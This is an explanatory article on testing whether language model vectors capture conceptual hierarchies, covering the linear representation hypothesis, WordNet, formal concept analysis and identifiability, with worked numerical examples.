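# Testing whether language model representations capture conceptual structure

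## Language model representations and what it means for them to have conceptual structure

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, or long lists of numbers, which researchers call the model's representations. People organize concepts by how they relate to one another. For example, an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal, and Tokyo is part of Japan. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have tried to find out whether the vectors reflect this organization. It isn't obvious that they should, because developers train models to predict the next piece of text, and that objective doesn't specify how concepts relate. Any conceptual structure therefore has to arise as a by-product of prediction.

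### From text to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single letter, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them (about 256,000 in Gemma, a family of open models from Google). A common word such as "dog" is usually a single token. Names often span several, so a method that studies one vector per vocabulary token cannot handle a name like "Babe Ruth".

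Each token enters the model as a vector from a lookup table, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state, its vector after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update then uses only the token's own vector. So "bass" starts with the same vector in every text, but after a few layers its hidden state can differ between "he hooked a bass" and "she plays the bass".

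After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position to produce the context vector, λ(x), where x is the text so far. The model also has an unembedding vector, γ(y), for each token y in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the input lookup table for these vectors, while others learn a separate one. Unlike the context vector, an unembedding vector does not depend on the text.

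The prediction comes from comparing the two. The model multiplies λ(x) and γ(y) coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. This sum is their dot product, λ(x)·γ(y), and it serves as the token's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y|x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / (the sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over every token y′ in the vocabulary)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the formula often appears in the shorter form P(y|x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

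Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors with two coordinates. The text is "The eggs belonged to the", and its context vector is (1, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.69 |
| trout | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| oak | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

The score for "owl" is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and its exponential is 4.48. The three exponentials add up to 6.50, so the probability of "owl" is 4.48 / 6.50 = 0.69. A real model does the same calculation with thousands of coordinates and a far larger vocabulary.

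Much of the theory of conceptual geometry starts from this formula, including *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). But the formula covers only the last step. In two models with 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues compared earlier hidden states directly with the unembedding vectors and found almost no trace of the eventual prediction until the final layers. When they applied a correction learned for each layer before making the comparison, the model's eventual choice ranked first in a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 about 20% of the time, from the first layer on. The information was there early, but in a form that doesn't match the unembedding vectors. A result about unembedding vectors therefore can't be assumed to hold for hidden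 states without a separate test.

### Directions, and the linear representation hypothesis

Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). In the example, "owl" and "trout" have the dot product 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so they are orthogonal, while "owl" and "oak" have a cosine of about −0.71. Stretching one of the axes changes these angles, so researchers often whiten the vectors (transform them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance) before measuring angles.

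A vector's direction is where it points, regardless of its length. In real models, the interesting directions seldom run along a coordinate axis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness. If a layer's vector extends far in that direction, the model represents the input at that layer as strongly involving fur.

The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that models encode concepts as directions of this kind. In the three-token model, the first coordinate separates animals from plants and the second separates birds from fish. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector moves it from (1, 0.5) to (2, 0.5), a step in the animal direction. The probability of "oak" drops from 6% to under 1%, and the difference goes to "owl" and "trout". The odds between those two do not change from about 2.7 to 1, because the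 difference between their vectors, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), is orthogonal to the step. Park and colleagues require any direction representing "animal" to leave the odds between animals unchanged in this way. If moving along it also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent some blend of the two concepts.

In 2013, researchers noticed this kind of structure in the word vectors of networks smaller than today's models, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that such regularities held up unevenly. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the puzzles in an early analogy test but under 30% in a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" still spread quickly, appearing in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

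The claim that a network's features are directions is ambiguous. If it means that every feature the network uses is a direction, it is almost certainly false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. If it means only that some features are directions, it is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify the model, layer, concept and data. The choice of concept can decide the result. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white disc only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers then tested whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

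"Linear" can mean several things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a constant offset between pairs of vectors (as with "king" and "queen"), a set of weights that reads a property off a vector, and a way to build a vector by adding feature directions. A computer stores an offset and a set of reading weights in the same format, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

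### WordNet and a small hierarchy

To compare vectors with human concepts, researchers need the concepts written down. A common source is WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes each entry as a synset, a set of synonyms that picks out one meaning, so {board, plank} and {board, committee} are different synsets. The builders recorded one synset as a kind of another if native speakers accept a sentence such as "A maple is a kind of tree". They also recorded which things are parts of others.

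The "kind of" links chain together. An oak is a tree, a tree is a plant and a plant is an organism, so an oak is an organism, and it inherits whatever holds of organisms in general. A concept hierarchy is an ordering of this sort, from general to specific. A small piece of one, with a few levels left out (WordNet puts "vertebrate" between "bird" and "animal", for instance), will serve as a running example:

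```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower   (rose, tulip)
│   └── tree     (oak, maple)
└── animal
    ├── bird     (owl, canary)
    └── fish     (trout, salmon)
```

Psychologists dispute how well such a tree describes human minds. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian found that people took longer to confirm "A canary can fly" than "A canary can sing", and longer still to confirm "A canary has skin". They attributed the extra time to climbing the tree from "canary" to "bird" to "animal". But people are also faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is, although both sit directly under "bird" in Quillian's theory. Many psychologists concluded that the theory was wrong. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and argued that reaction times reflect how people use words more than what the words mean. A model whose vector for "bird" is closer to "robin" than to "ostrich"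 would fit WordNet slightly worse but might fit human minds better.

Synsets also don't correspond neatly to tokens. WordNet separates living plants from factories, but the token "plant" has one unembedding vector for both senses. A hidden state can distinguish them because it depends on the surrounding text. Researchers who want to test relations between names, such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", usually have to find their hierarchy outside WordNet and its successor. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, and the maintained successor, Open English Wordnet, moved proper nouns into a separate resource in its December 2025 edition.

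### Readable, mirrored, used

The statement that a model "represents" this hierarchy can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

Conceptual information may be readable from a model's representations. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a vector, on the vectors of some plant and animal words. If the probe then sorts "salmon" and "tulip" correctly without having been trained on either, the vectors carry the distinction between plants and animals. Testing this requires comparing the probe's accuracy on new words with its accuracy when the labels are scrambled. Probes are usually linear because, as *Use and usability* (2026) explains, a simple decoder serves as a proxy for what the next stage of processing could extract. A powerful enough decoder might compute the answer from vectors in which it was barely accessible.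 This argument assumes that the next stage is also limited to simple decoding.

A model's representations may mirror the hierarchy, meaning that relations between the vectors match relations between the concepts. A hierarchy can be readable from the vectors without being mirrored in them. Suppose every bird word has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), every fish word (0, 1, 0, 0), every tree word (0, 0, 1, 0) and every flower word (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear probe can pick out the animals perfectly by adding the first two coordinates, but the four groups are orthogonal and equally far apart, so birds are no closer to fish than to trees in distance or angle. A claim of mirroring needs a geometric prediction, stated before measuring, that holds for the real hierarchy and fails for a scrambled one. The prediction also has to specify which geometric relation should match the hierarchy, since vectors can match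 it in one respect and not in another.

Finally, the model may use the arrangement when it predicts. To show this, researchers have to change the internal vector and check whether the output changes as the hierarchy implies it should. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates the risk of skipping this step with work on human vision, where scientists can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

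In language models too, a probe can read a concept from directions that have little effect on the output. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hidden states in four models, using names such as "Tokyo" and asking for the parent concept. On a hierarchy of organisms, their linear method picked the right parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, a larger one from Alibaba. When they pushed the hidden states towards a different parent, the new parent overtook the old one in 65% of cases in the Llama model but only 12% in the Qwen model. Qwen3 14B may still use the hierarchy along directions that this method did not find. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in small models trained on nested brackets.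 Researchers can compute the correct mechanism exactly for that task, so a missed direction is a less likely explanation there.

Philosophers add the requirement that a model succeed at its tasks because its internal structure matches the things it stands for. This has to be tested separately because, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a structure might affect a model's output even if its resemblance to the world plays no part in that effect. In the running example, researchers would need to show that the model gets worse at questions about birds and fish as its arrangement of them departs from the real hierarchy, a much stronger result than showing that an edit can turn "owl" into "oak".

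## Writing down the structure: sets, trees, relations and attributes

Researchers can write down a set of concepts in several ways, which don't all record the same facts. A zoologist would group an eagle with a dove because both are birds, while a shepherd might group it with a wolf because both hunt. A model's vectors could match one grouping but not the other, so the result of a test depends partly on which grouping the researchers wrote down.

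### Sets of words

The simplest definition uses only lists of words. In their 2024 paper on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues attach to each concept w the set Y(w) of tokens that fall under it. A concept z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). With a vocabulary of only four animals,

Y(animal) = {dove, eagle, wolf, fish}

Y(bird) = {dove, eagle}

Both bird words are also animal words, so "bird" is subordinate to "animal". The definition also applies to contrasts. The contrast between dove and eagle is subordinate to the classification {bird, mammal, fish} because both animals have the value "bird". The contrast between eagle and wolf is not subordinate to that classification, because their values differ.

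All that matters about a concept here is its extension, the set of things that fall under it. In the four-animal vocabulary, Y(flier) and Y(bird) are both {dove, eagle}, so "flier" and "bird" count as the same concept. They differ only if the vocabulary also contains a word like "penguin" or "bat". Membership is all or nothing, so a dove can't be a better example of a bird than an eagle is.

The data for this approach is easy to collect. For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collected the words in every synset below it, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. The cut-off favours broad concepts, since a narrow one such as "dove" has far fewer than 50 single-token words beneath it.

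### Concepts as causes of the output

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from a different intuition, that a concept is anything about the output that could change while the rest stays the same. Formally, a concept is a latent (unobserved) variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the output Y. Y(W = w) is the output that would result from setting W to w and leaving everything else alone. If W is the language of the output, switching it from English to French turns "dove" into "colombe" and "eagle" into "aigle".

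Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if the output Y(W = w, Z = z) is well defined for every combination of values. The contrasts English–French and dove–eagle are causally separable, because all four words ("dove", "eagle", "colombe" and "aigle") exist. English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because no output can be both French and Russian.

Causal separability captures independence but can't express hierarchy. "Bird" and "animal" fail the test because there is no bird that isn't an animal, while "French" and "Russian" fail it because they exclude each other. In both cases a combination is missing, and the definition doesn't distinguish one concept containing another from two concepts excluding each other. Researchers also need the subset definition to describe a hierarchy.

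*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) also treats concepts as latent variables, but in its account a concept such as tense or sentiment helps to produce both the context and the next token. For example, a writer with a bird in mind writes "The eggs belonged to the" and then "owl". In the earlier account, the context comes first and makes "bird" a likely value for whatever follows. The 2026 account is a hypothesis about how text is produced, while the earlier one is about what would change in a model's output, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other.

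The causal approach needs pairs of words that differ in a single concept. Pairs for male and female are easy to find, but pairs for bird and mammal are not, because no mammal corresponds to "eagle" in the way that "queen" corresponds to "king". Even a good pair can be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in sex, in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Some concepts, such as truth, have no suitable words at all, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue.

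They solve this with pairs of prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one. They subtract one hidden state from the other, rescale the differences to a common length and add them up. This works for any concept that people can illustrate with prompts, but it defines the concept as whatever separates the two sets of prompts. If the truthful prompts also tend to be longer, the resulting direction will partly reflect prompt length.

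### Distances and facts

In a tree, researchers can count the links between two concepts. Here is one for the four animals:

```
animal
├── bird     (dove, eagle)
├── mammal   (wolf)
└── fish
```

The shortest path from "dove" to "eagle" has two links, the path to "fish" has three and the path to "wolf" has four. Park and colleagues convert such distances into similarities with the formula 1 / (1 + distance), which gives 0.33 for the eagle, 0.25 for the fish and 0.20 for the wolf. By this measure, the dove is more similar to the fish than to the wolf, although birds and mammals are more closely related to each other than to any fish. This happens only because "fish" has no kinds listed under it and so sits one level higher than "wolf".

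Real trees have the same problem. The number of links between two words depends on how finely lexicographers divided that part of the vocabulary, as well as on how alike the things are. Scores that reward shared ancestry have a different problem, because they can be sizeable even for things that are not much alike. *Python 3 Text Processing with NLTK 3 Cookbook* uses such a score on WordNet and finds that "dog" and "cookbook" are 38% similar, because both descend from "physical entity" and "object".

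WordNet isn't strictly a tree either. *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the documentation for the language-processing library NLTK, lists two parents for "dog", "canine" and "domestic animal". In the hierarchy that NLTK prints, "domestic animal" sits directly under "animal", so a dog is two links from "animal" by that route. The other route takes seven links, through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate. A wolf has only the long route, so by shortest path it is much further from "animal" than a dog is. Researchers who need a true tree have to delete one of the parents. Deleting the link to "canine" would change the lowest ancestor that "dog" shares with "cat" from "carnivore" to "animal".

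Some researchers have built vectors to represent hierarchies. Lee and colleagues mention boxes for relations between sets, and hyperbolic space for trees. Hyperbolic space has so much room far from its centre that a large tree fits into a few dimensions. Researchers who used it considered ordinary Euclidean space a poor fit for hierarchies, but most tests of language models measure Euclidean angles and distances.

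Distances also discard the direction and the kind of each link. A triple keeps both, by recording a subject, a relation and an object:

- (dove, is a, bird)
- (eagle, hunts, fish)
- (wolf, member of, pack)

WordNet supplies some of these relations, including membership (a dog is a member of a pack). The names can be any length, so the list can include "Babe Ruth".

A list of triples doesn't specify what follows from it. "Is a" is transitive, so if a dove is a bird and a bird is an animal, a dove is an animal. "Member of" often isn't, because a worker can belong to a union, and the union to a federation, without the worker being a member of the federation. Missing triples are also ambiguous. If (eagle, hunts, dove) isn't in the list, perhaps eagles don't hunt doves, or perhaps nobody recorded that they do.

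A triple does not imply any particular geometry, so researchers have to add an assumption, for example that a single linear function maps each animal's vector to its parent's vector. An assumption that works for one relation can fail for another. One study of Llama 2 in Lee and colleagues' collection found a consistent direction from countries to their capitals, but none from wholes to their parts.

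### Objects and attributes

Word sets, trees and triples start with categories that somebody has already named. Formal concept analysis derives the categories from a table of objects and attributes. Rudolf Wille and colleagues in Darmstadt began developing it in the early 1980s. The table below is a smaller version of an example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis*. A cross means that the animal has the attribute.

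| | fly | hunt | swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | × | | |
| eagle | × | × | |
| wolf | | × | |
| fish | | | × |

The method uses two operations. One takes a set of animals and returns all the attributes they share, and the other takes a set of attributes and returns all the animals that have every one of them. A formal concept is a set of animals (its extent) and a set of attributes (its intent) for which applying the operations to either set returns the other. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines "red" in much the same way, by pairing the description with everything that satisfies it.

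For instance, the fliers are the dove and the eagle, and flying is the only attribute they share, so ({dove, eagle}, {fly}) is a formal concept. The set {dove, wolf} is not an extent. Those two share no attributes, and asking for animals with no particular attributes returns all four. Since there are only three attributes, it is easy to try every combination:

| Attributes chosen | Animals that have them all | Attributes those animals share |
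|---|---|---|
| none | dove, eagle, wolf, fish | none |
| fly | dove, eagle | fly |
| hunt | eagle, wolf | hunt |
| swim | fish | swim |
| fly, hunt | eagle | fly, hunt |
| fly, swim | none | fly, hunt, swim |
| hunt, swim | none | fly, hunt, swim |
| fly, hunt, swim | none | fly, hunt, swim |

An empty set of animals counts as sharing every attribute, because it has no member that lacks one. The last three rows therefore give the same concept, which leaves six. One concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's:

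```
              dove, eagle, wolf, fish
                 (no attributes)
              /         |         \
    dove, eagle    eagle, wolf     fish
       (fly)         (hunt)       (swim)
              \       /             |
                eagle               |
             (fly, hunt)            |
                      \            /
                       (no animals)
                    (fly, hunt, swim)
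```

Concepts lower in the diagram have fewer animals and more attributes. The meet of two concepts is the highest concept that lies below both. The meet of the fliers and the hunters contains only the eagle, and "bird of prey" would be a reasonable name for it. The join of two concepts is the lowest concept that lies above both, and it has only the attributes they share. The fliers and the hunters share none, so their join is the top concept, which includes the fish. A join can therefore contain more animals than the two concepts put together, in this case because no attribute in the table picks out exactly the dove, the eagle and the wolf.

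A lattice is an ordering in which any two elements have a meet and a join. Galasso (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis*, stresses that each table produces exactly one lattice, with no settings to adjust. This makes the method attractive, but a poor table will produce a poor lattice. In Galasso's example, a table of software tools, the tools that run on Mac OS are the same ones that run on Linux, so no concept contains one attribute without the other. Likewise, if the animal table had a column for feathers, "has feathers" and "fly" would always occur together unless we also added a flightless bird such as a penguin.

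A formal concept doesn't need a name. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, observe that English has no common term for birds that swim and hunt, although these form a formal concept in a table with the right birds. Such unnamed concepts could matter to a model, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand and leaves the others largely unexplored.

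Every yes/no table produces a lattice, so finding one in a language model is not in itself a discovery. Any two formal concepts have a meet, because the animals in both extents are exactly those that have every attribute from the two intents, and so they form an extent too. The two concepts also have a join, which is the meet of all the concepts that lie above both. There is always at least one such concept, the top of the lattice.

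This argument doesn't depend on what the crosses mean. If the rows for "dove" and "fish" are swapped, so that fish fly and doves swim, the lattice keeps the same shape. Arbitrary crosses don't make it simpler either. If the dove hunts and swims, the eagle swims, the wolf flies, and the fish flies and hunts, the table has seven formal concepts, one more than the sensible table.

The existence of a lattice is not evidence about a model, because random vectors and random directions also yield one. Setting a threshold for each attribute turns them into a table, and the table determines a lattice. The existence theorem in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* applies to both random vectors and trained models. Evidence can only come from a match between the table computed from the model's representations and a table from another source, and the paper's experiments test for such a match.

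Turning a model's output into crosses also requires choosing a threshold. Xiong and Staab use models trained to fill in blanks. They take a sentence pattern saying that an animal can do something, and calculate the probability of each animal given the action, or of each action given the animal. They rescale the logarithms of these probabilities to run from 0 to 1 and put a cross wherever the result exceeds the threshold, which is 0.5 in their illustration. Suppose "fish" and "hunt" score 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the fish and hunter concepts are separate. At 0.4, fish gains a cross for hunting, so every swimmer in the table is a hunter and the fish concept moves below the hunter concept. That cross is debatable, since some fish, such as pike, hunt, while others, such as grass carp, eat plants.

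Formal concept analysis needs a table recording whether each object has each attribute. WordNet doesn't supply this. For *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, the language model GPT-4o chose the attributes and filled in the tables. Comparing another model's vectors with such a table therefore measures whether they agree with GPT-4o's answers. If both models picked up the same mistake from their training text, it will count as a success.

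### Typicality and conceptual spaces

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were. Among birds, robins ranked near the top and penguins near the bottom. Psychologists call how good an example something is its typicality. Prototype theory explains typicality by proposing that people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a central example, the prototype.

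The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors expressed this idea geometrically in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Each thing is a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as size or hue, and similar things lie close together. A natural concept fills a convex region, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point on the straight line between them. One way to obtain such regions is to give each concept a prototype and assign every point to the nearest prototype.

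Suppose the dimensions are flying, hunting and swimming, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prototype for "bird" is at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The positions below are invented.

| Animal | Position | Distance from the bird prototype |
|---|---|---|
| dove | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.22 |
| eagle | (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.81 |
| wolf | (0, 1, 0) | 1.21 |
| fish | (0, 0.4, 1) | 1.29 |
| penguin | (0, 1, 0.9) | 1.45 |

The dove is now a more typical bird than the eagle, which neither the word sets nor the table of crosses could express. But the penguin, which is a bird, is further from the prototype than the wolf, which isn't. Adding dimensions for feathers and beaks would help, but typicality and membership may not be the same thing. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though 447 is just as much an odd number.

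In the theory of Park and colleagues, a perfect direction for "animal" gives every animal word the same dot product, so a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. They expect some scatter in real models and treat it as imperfection. But if a model encoded typicality along that direction, that would also produce scatter. Comparing the scatter with human typicality ratings would help to distinguish typicality from imperfection.

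There are also ways to soften a yes/no table without adopting prototypes. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, an object has an attribute to the degree

1 / (1 + exp(−α(s − τ)))

where s is the dot product of the object's vector with the attribute's direction, τ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the boundary is. With α = 10 and τ = 0.5, a fish that scores 0.4 on hunting is a hunter to degree 0.27, and an eagle that scores 1 is a hunter to degree 0.99. As α grows, the formula approaches a plain yes or no. Unlike distance from a prototype, this degree keeps rising as an object moves further along the direction, so the most extreme hunter counts as the best example.

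Conceptual spaces represent similarity well but relations poorly. The positions of the eagle and the fish don't show that eagles eat fish. Negation is awkward too, because the region outside a convex region is usually not convex, so "not a bird" isn't a natural concept in Gärdenfors's sense. The usual data is human similarity judgements, which take a lot of work to collect. Comparing every pair of the 593 noun concepts that Park and colleagues took from WordNet would take 175,528 judgements from each participant.

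### WordNet as ground truth

Researchers often treat WordNet as the correct answer because it is much cheaper to use than human judgements. This introduces some errors that have nothing to do with the model. For example, WordNet lists "dove" as both a bird and an opponent of war, and "wolf" as both a mammal and a man who pursues women. Park and colleagues put a word in Y(w) if any of its synsets lies below w, so both words belong to "person" as well as to "animal". As with "plant", each word has only one unembedding vector for all its senses. In the causal approach, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that the output word determines the value of the concept, but "dove" on its own doesn't determine whether the text is about a bird or a politician.

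A method that accepts only single-token names leaves gaps in the hierarchy. *Basic Usage*, the guide to the WordNet library Wn, shows "hound" under "hunting dog", which is under "dog", but such a method has no vector for "hunting dog". If the researchers connect "hound" directly to "dog", they shorten the path from two links to one, and if they don't, "hound" is no longer under "dog". Averaging the hidden states of the two tokens in "hunting dog" produces a vector for it, but of a different kind from the one for "dog".

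People also disagree about the hierarchy itself. A lungfish is more closely related to a wolf than to a trout, so biologists who classify strictly by descent don't recognise fish as a group, but cooks and anglers do. WordNet mixes the two perspectives. It gives "dog" two parents: "canine", a biological category, and "domestic animal", which describes an animal's role in human life. Language models are trained on both biology textbooks and cookbooks, so their vectors may fit one classification in some contexts and a different one in others. A poor match with WordNet could mean that a model has no hierarchy for these words, or that it has a different one. Comparing the same vectors with an evolutionary tree would help distinguish these possibilities.

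## What next-token training fixes and what it leaves to the researcher

Once researchers have written down a hierarchy, they need something in the model to compare it with. The training objective doesn't determine the angles and distances between vectors, which are the obvious choice. It depends only on the predicted probabilities, and very different arrangements of vectors can produce exactly the same probabilities.

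### Same probabilities, different angles

Suppose a model has two tokens with unembedding vectors γ₁ = (1, 0) and γ₂ = (0, 1), and some text has the context vector λ = (2, 1). The tokens' scores are 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. We can apply the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] to the unembedding vectors, so that each (a, b) becomes (a + b, b). We compensate by applying A⁻ᵀ (the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped) to the context vector, so that (a, b) becomes (a, b − a).

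| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| γ₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| γ₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| λ | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Score of token 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of token 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle between γ₁ and γ₂ | 90° | 45° |

The angle has halved, but the output is the same. The output stays the same for every text and every invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can undo), because the two changes cancel in the dot product: (Aγ)·(A⁻ᵀλ) = γ·λ. In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues point out that the origin is arbitrary too. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector shifts all the scores for a given text by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output.

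A researcher who picks A after seeing the vectors can make any linearly independent set of directions (a set in which none is a linear combination of the others) exactly orthogonal. The smallest LLaMA-2 model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the researcher could make up to 4,096 "concepts" mutually orthogonal, including meaningless ones.

Researchers can also keep the vectors and change the inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one inner product, and the others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a matrix. Using M = AᵀA gives the same angles as transforming the vectors by A. In the example, M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] puts the original γ₁ and γ₂ at 45°. A claim that two concepts are orthogonal is therefore incomplete until it specifies an inner product, and it is weak evidence if the researchers chose the inner product to make those concepts orthogonal.

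### Claims that don't depend on the choice

In the earlier three-token model, "owl" is at (1, 1), "trout" at (1, −1) and "oak" at (−1, 0). The same transformation moves "owl" to (2, 1) and "trout" to (0, −1), so the angle between them grows from 90° to 117°. The step in the animal direction, which is added to the context vector, changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and the difference between "owl" and "trout" changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2). The dot product of the step and the difference must still be 0, because the step does not change the odds between "owl" and "trout", and the transformation preserves the model's probabilities.

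So the model's behaviour determines whether a context-side vector is orthogonal to an unembedding difference, but not whether two unembedding vectors are orthogonal to each other. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. The table applies their classification, along with a few facts of linear algebra, to claims about concepts.

| Claim | Unchanged by every invertible map? |
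|---|---|
| The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" | Yes |
| A flat boundary separates the animal words from the plant words | Yes |
| One set of directions lies inside the space that another set spans | Yes |
| A concept fills a convex region | Yes |
| Two concept vectors are orthogonal | No |
| The nearest neighbour of "owl" is "canary" | No |
| The vector for "bird" is longer than the vector for "animal" | No |

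Some of the robust claims are of little use for hierarchies. For instance, the space spanned by the bird words always lies inside the space spanned by the animal words, because every bird word is also an animal word. Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces are only partly robust. Convex regions stay convex, but a thing's nearest prototype can change, and so can the typicality ratings and category boundaries that depend on prototypes.

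When a change of coordinates multiplies the context vectors by a matrix, it multiplies steering vectors, which researchers add to context vectors, by the same matrix. A probe's weights, however, must be multiplied by the matrix's inverse transpose to keep giving the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probe weights into steering vectors works in all coordinate systems unless it uses an inner product. Researchers who add probe weights to a context vector have therefore chosen an inner product, usually without saying so. The standard penalty on large weights, which many people use when training probes, also makes the result depend on the coordinates.

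### Identifiability

The invariance shows that training leaves at least this much undetermined, and identifiability theorems show that, under certain conditions, nothing else is undetermined at the last layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models assign the same probability to every token after every text, then one model's context vectors are the other's multiplied by a single invertible matrix.

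The three-token model illustrates the proof. The log odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores, which is 1 for "owl" against "trout" and 2.5 for "owl" against "oak". Each number is the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, which is the same for every text. The probabilities therefore determine the pair (1, 2.5) for this text and a similar pair for any other text, and each pair is the context vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. A second model with the same probabilities gives the same pairs, so its context vectors can differ from the first model's only by an invertible matrix. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this fact to compress a model's output probabilities without losing information in the final hidden state.

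The argument needs as many linearly independent differences as the vectors have coordinates, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition and also allows the two models' vectors to have different numbers of coordinates. In its version, a linear map connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores. For example, if every context vector ends in a zero, the last coordinate of an unembedding vector never affects a score, so it could be 5 for "owl" and −80 for "trout".

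Training fixes parallel differences between word vectors only within the part of the vectors that affects next-token probabilities, where they are equivalent to a statement about those probabilities. If "easy" to "easiest" is the same step as "lucky" to "luckiest", then any text that makes "easiest" ten times as likely as "easy" also makes "luckiest" ten times as likely as "lucky". The paper's title refers to a further result about questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear function maps the text's context vector to the relevant part of the context vector for the text followed by the question. Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same probabilities have this property or none do.

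Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot whole vectors, although the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others. If so, the angles in a trained model may not be arbitrary, even though the objective doesn't determine them. The theorems can't settle this because they allow the two vector functions to take any form.

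They also assume that the models' probabilities match exactly, which two separately trained models' probabilities never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that a near match isn't enough. They constructed pairs of models with an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, even though no linear map even approximately relates their context vectors. Both models in a pair are almost certain of the same answer, so the way they divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers barely affects the divergence. But the geometry also depends on the logarithms of those small probabilities.

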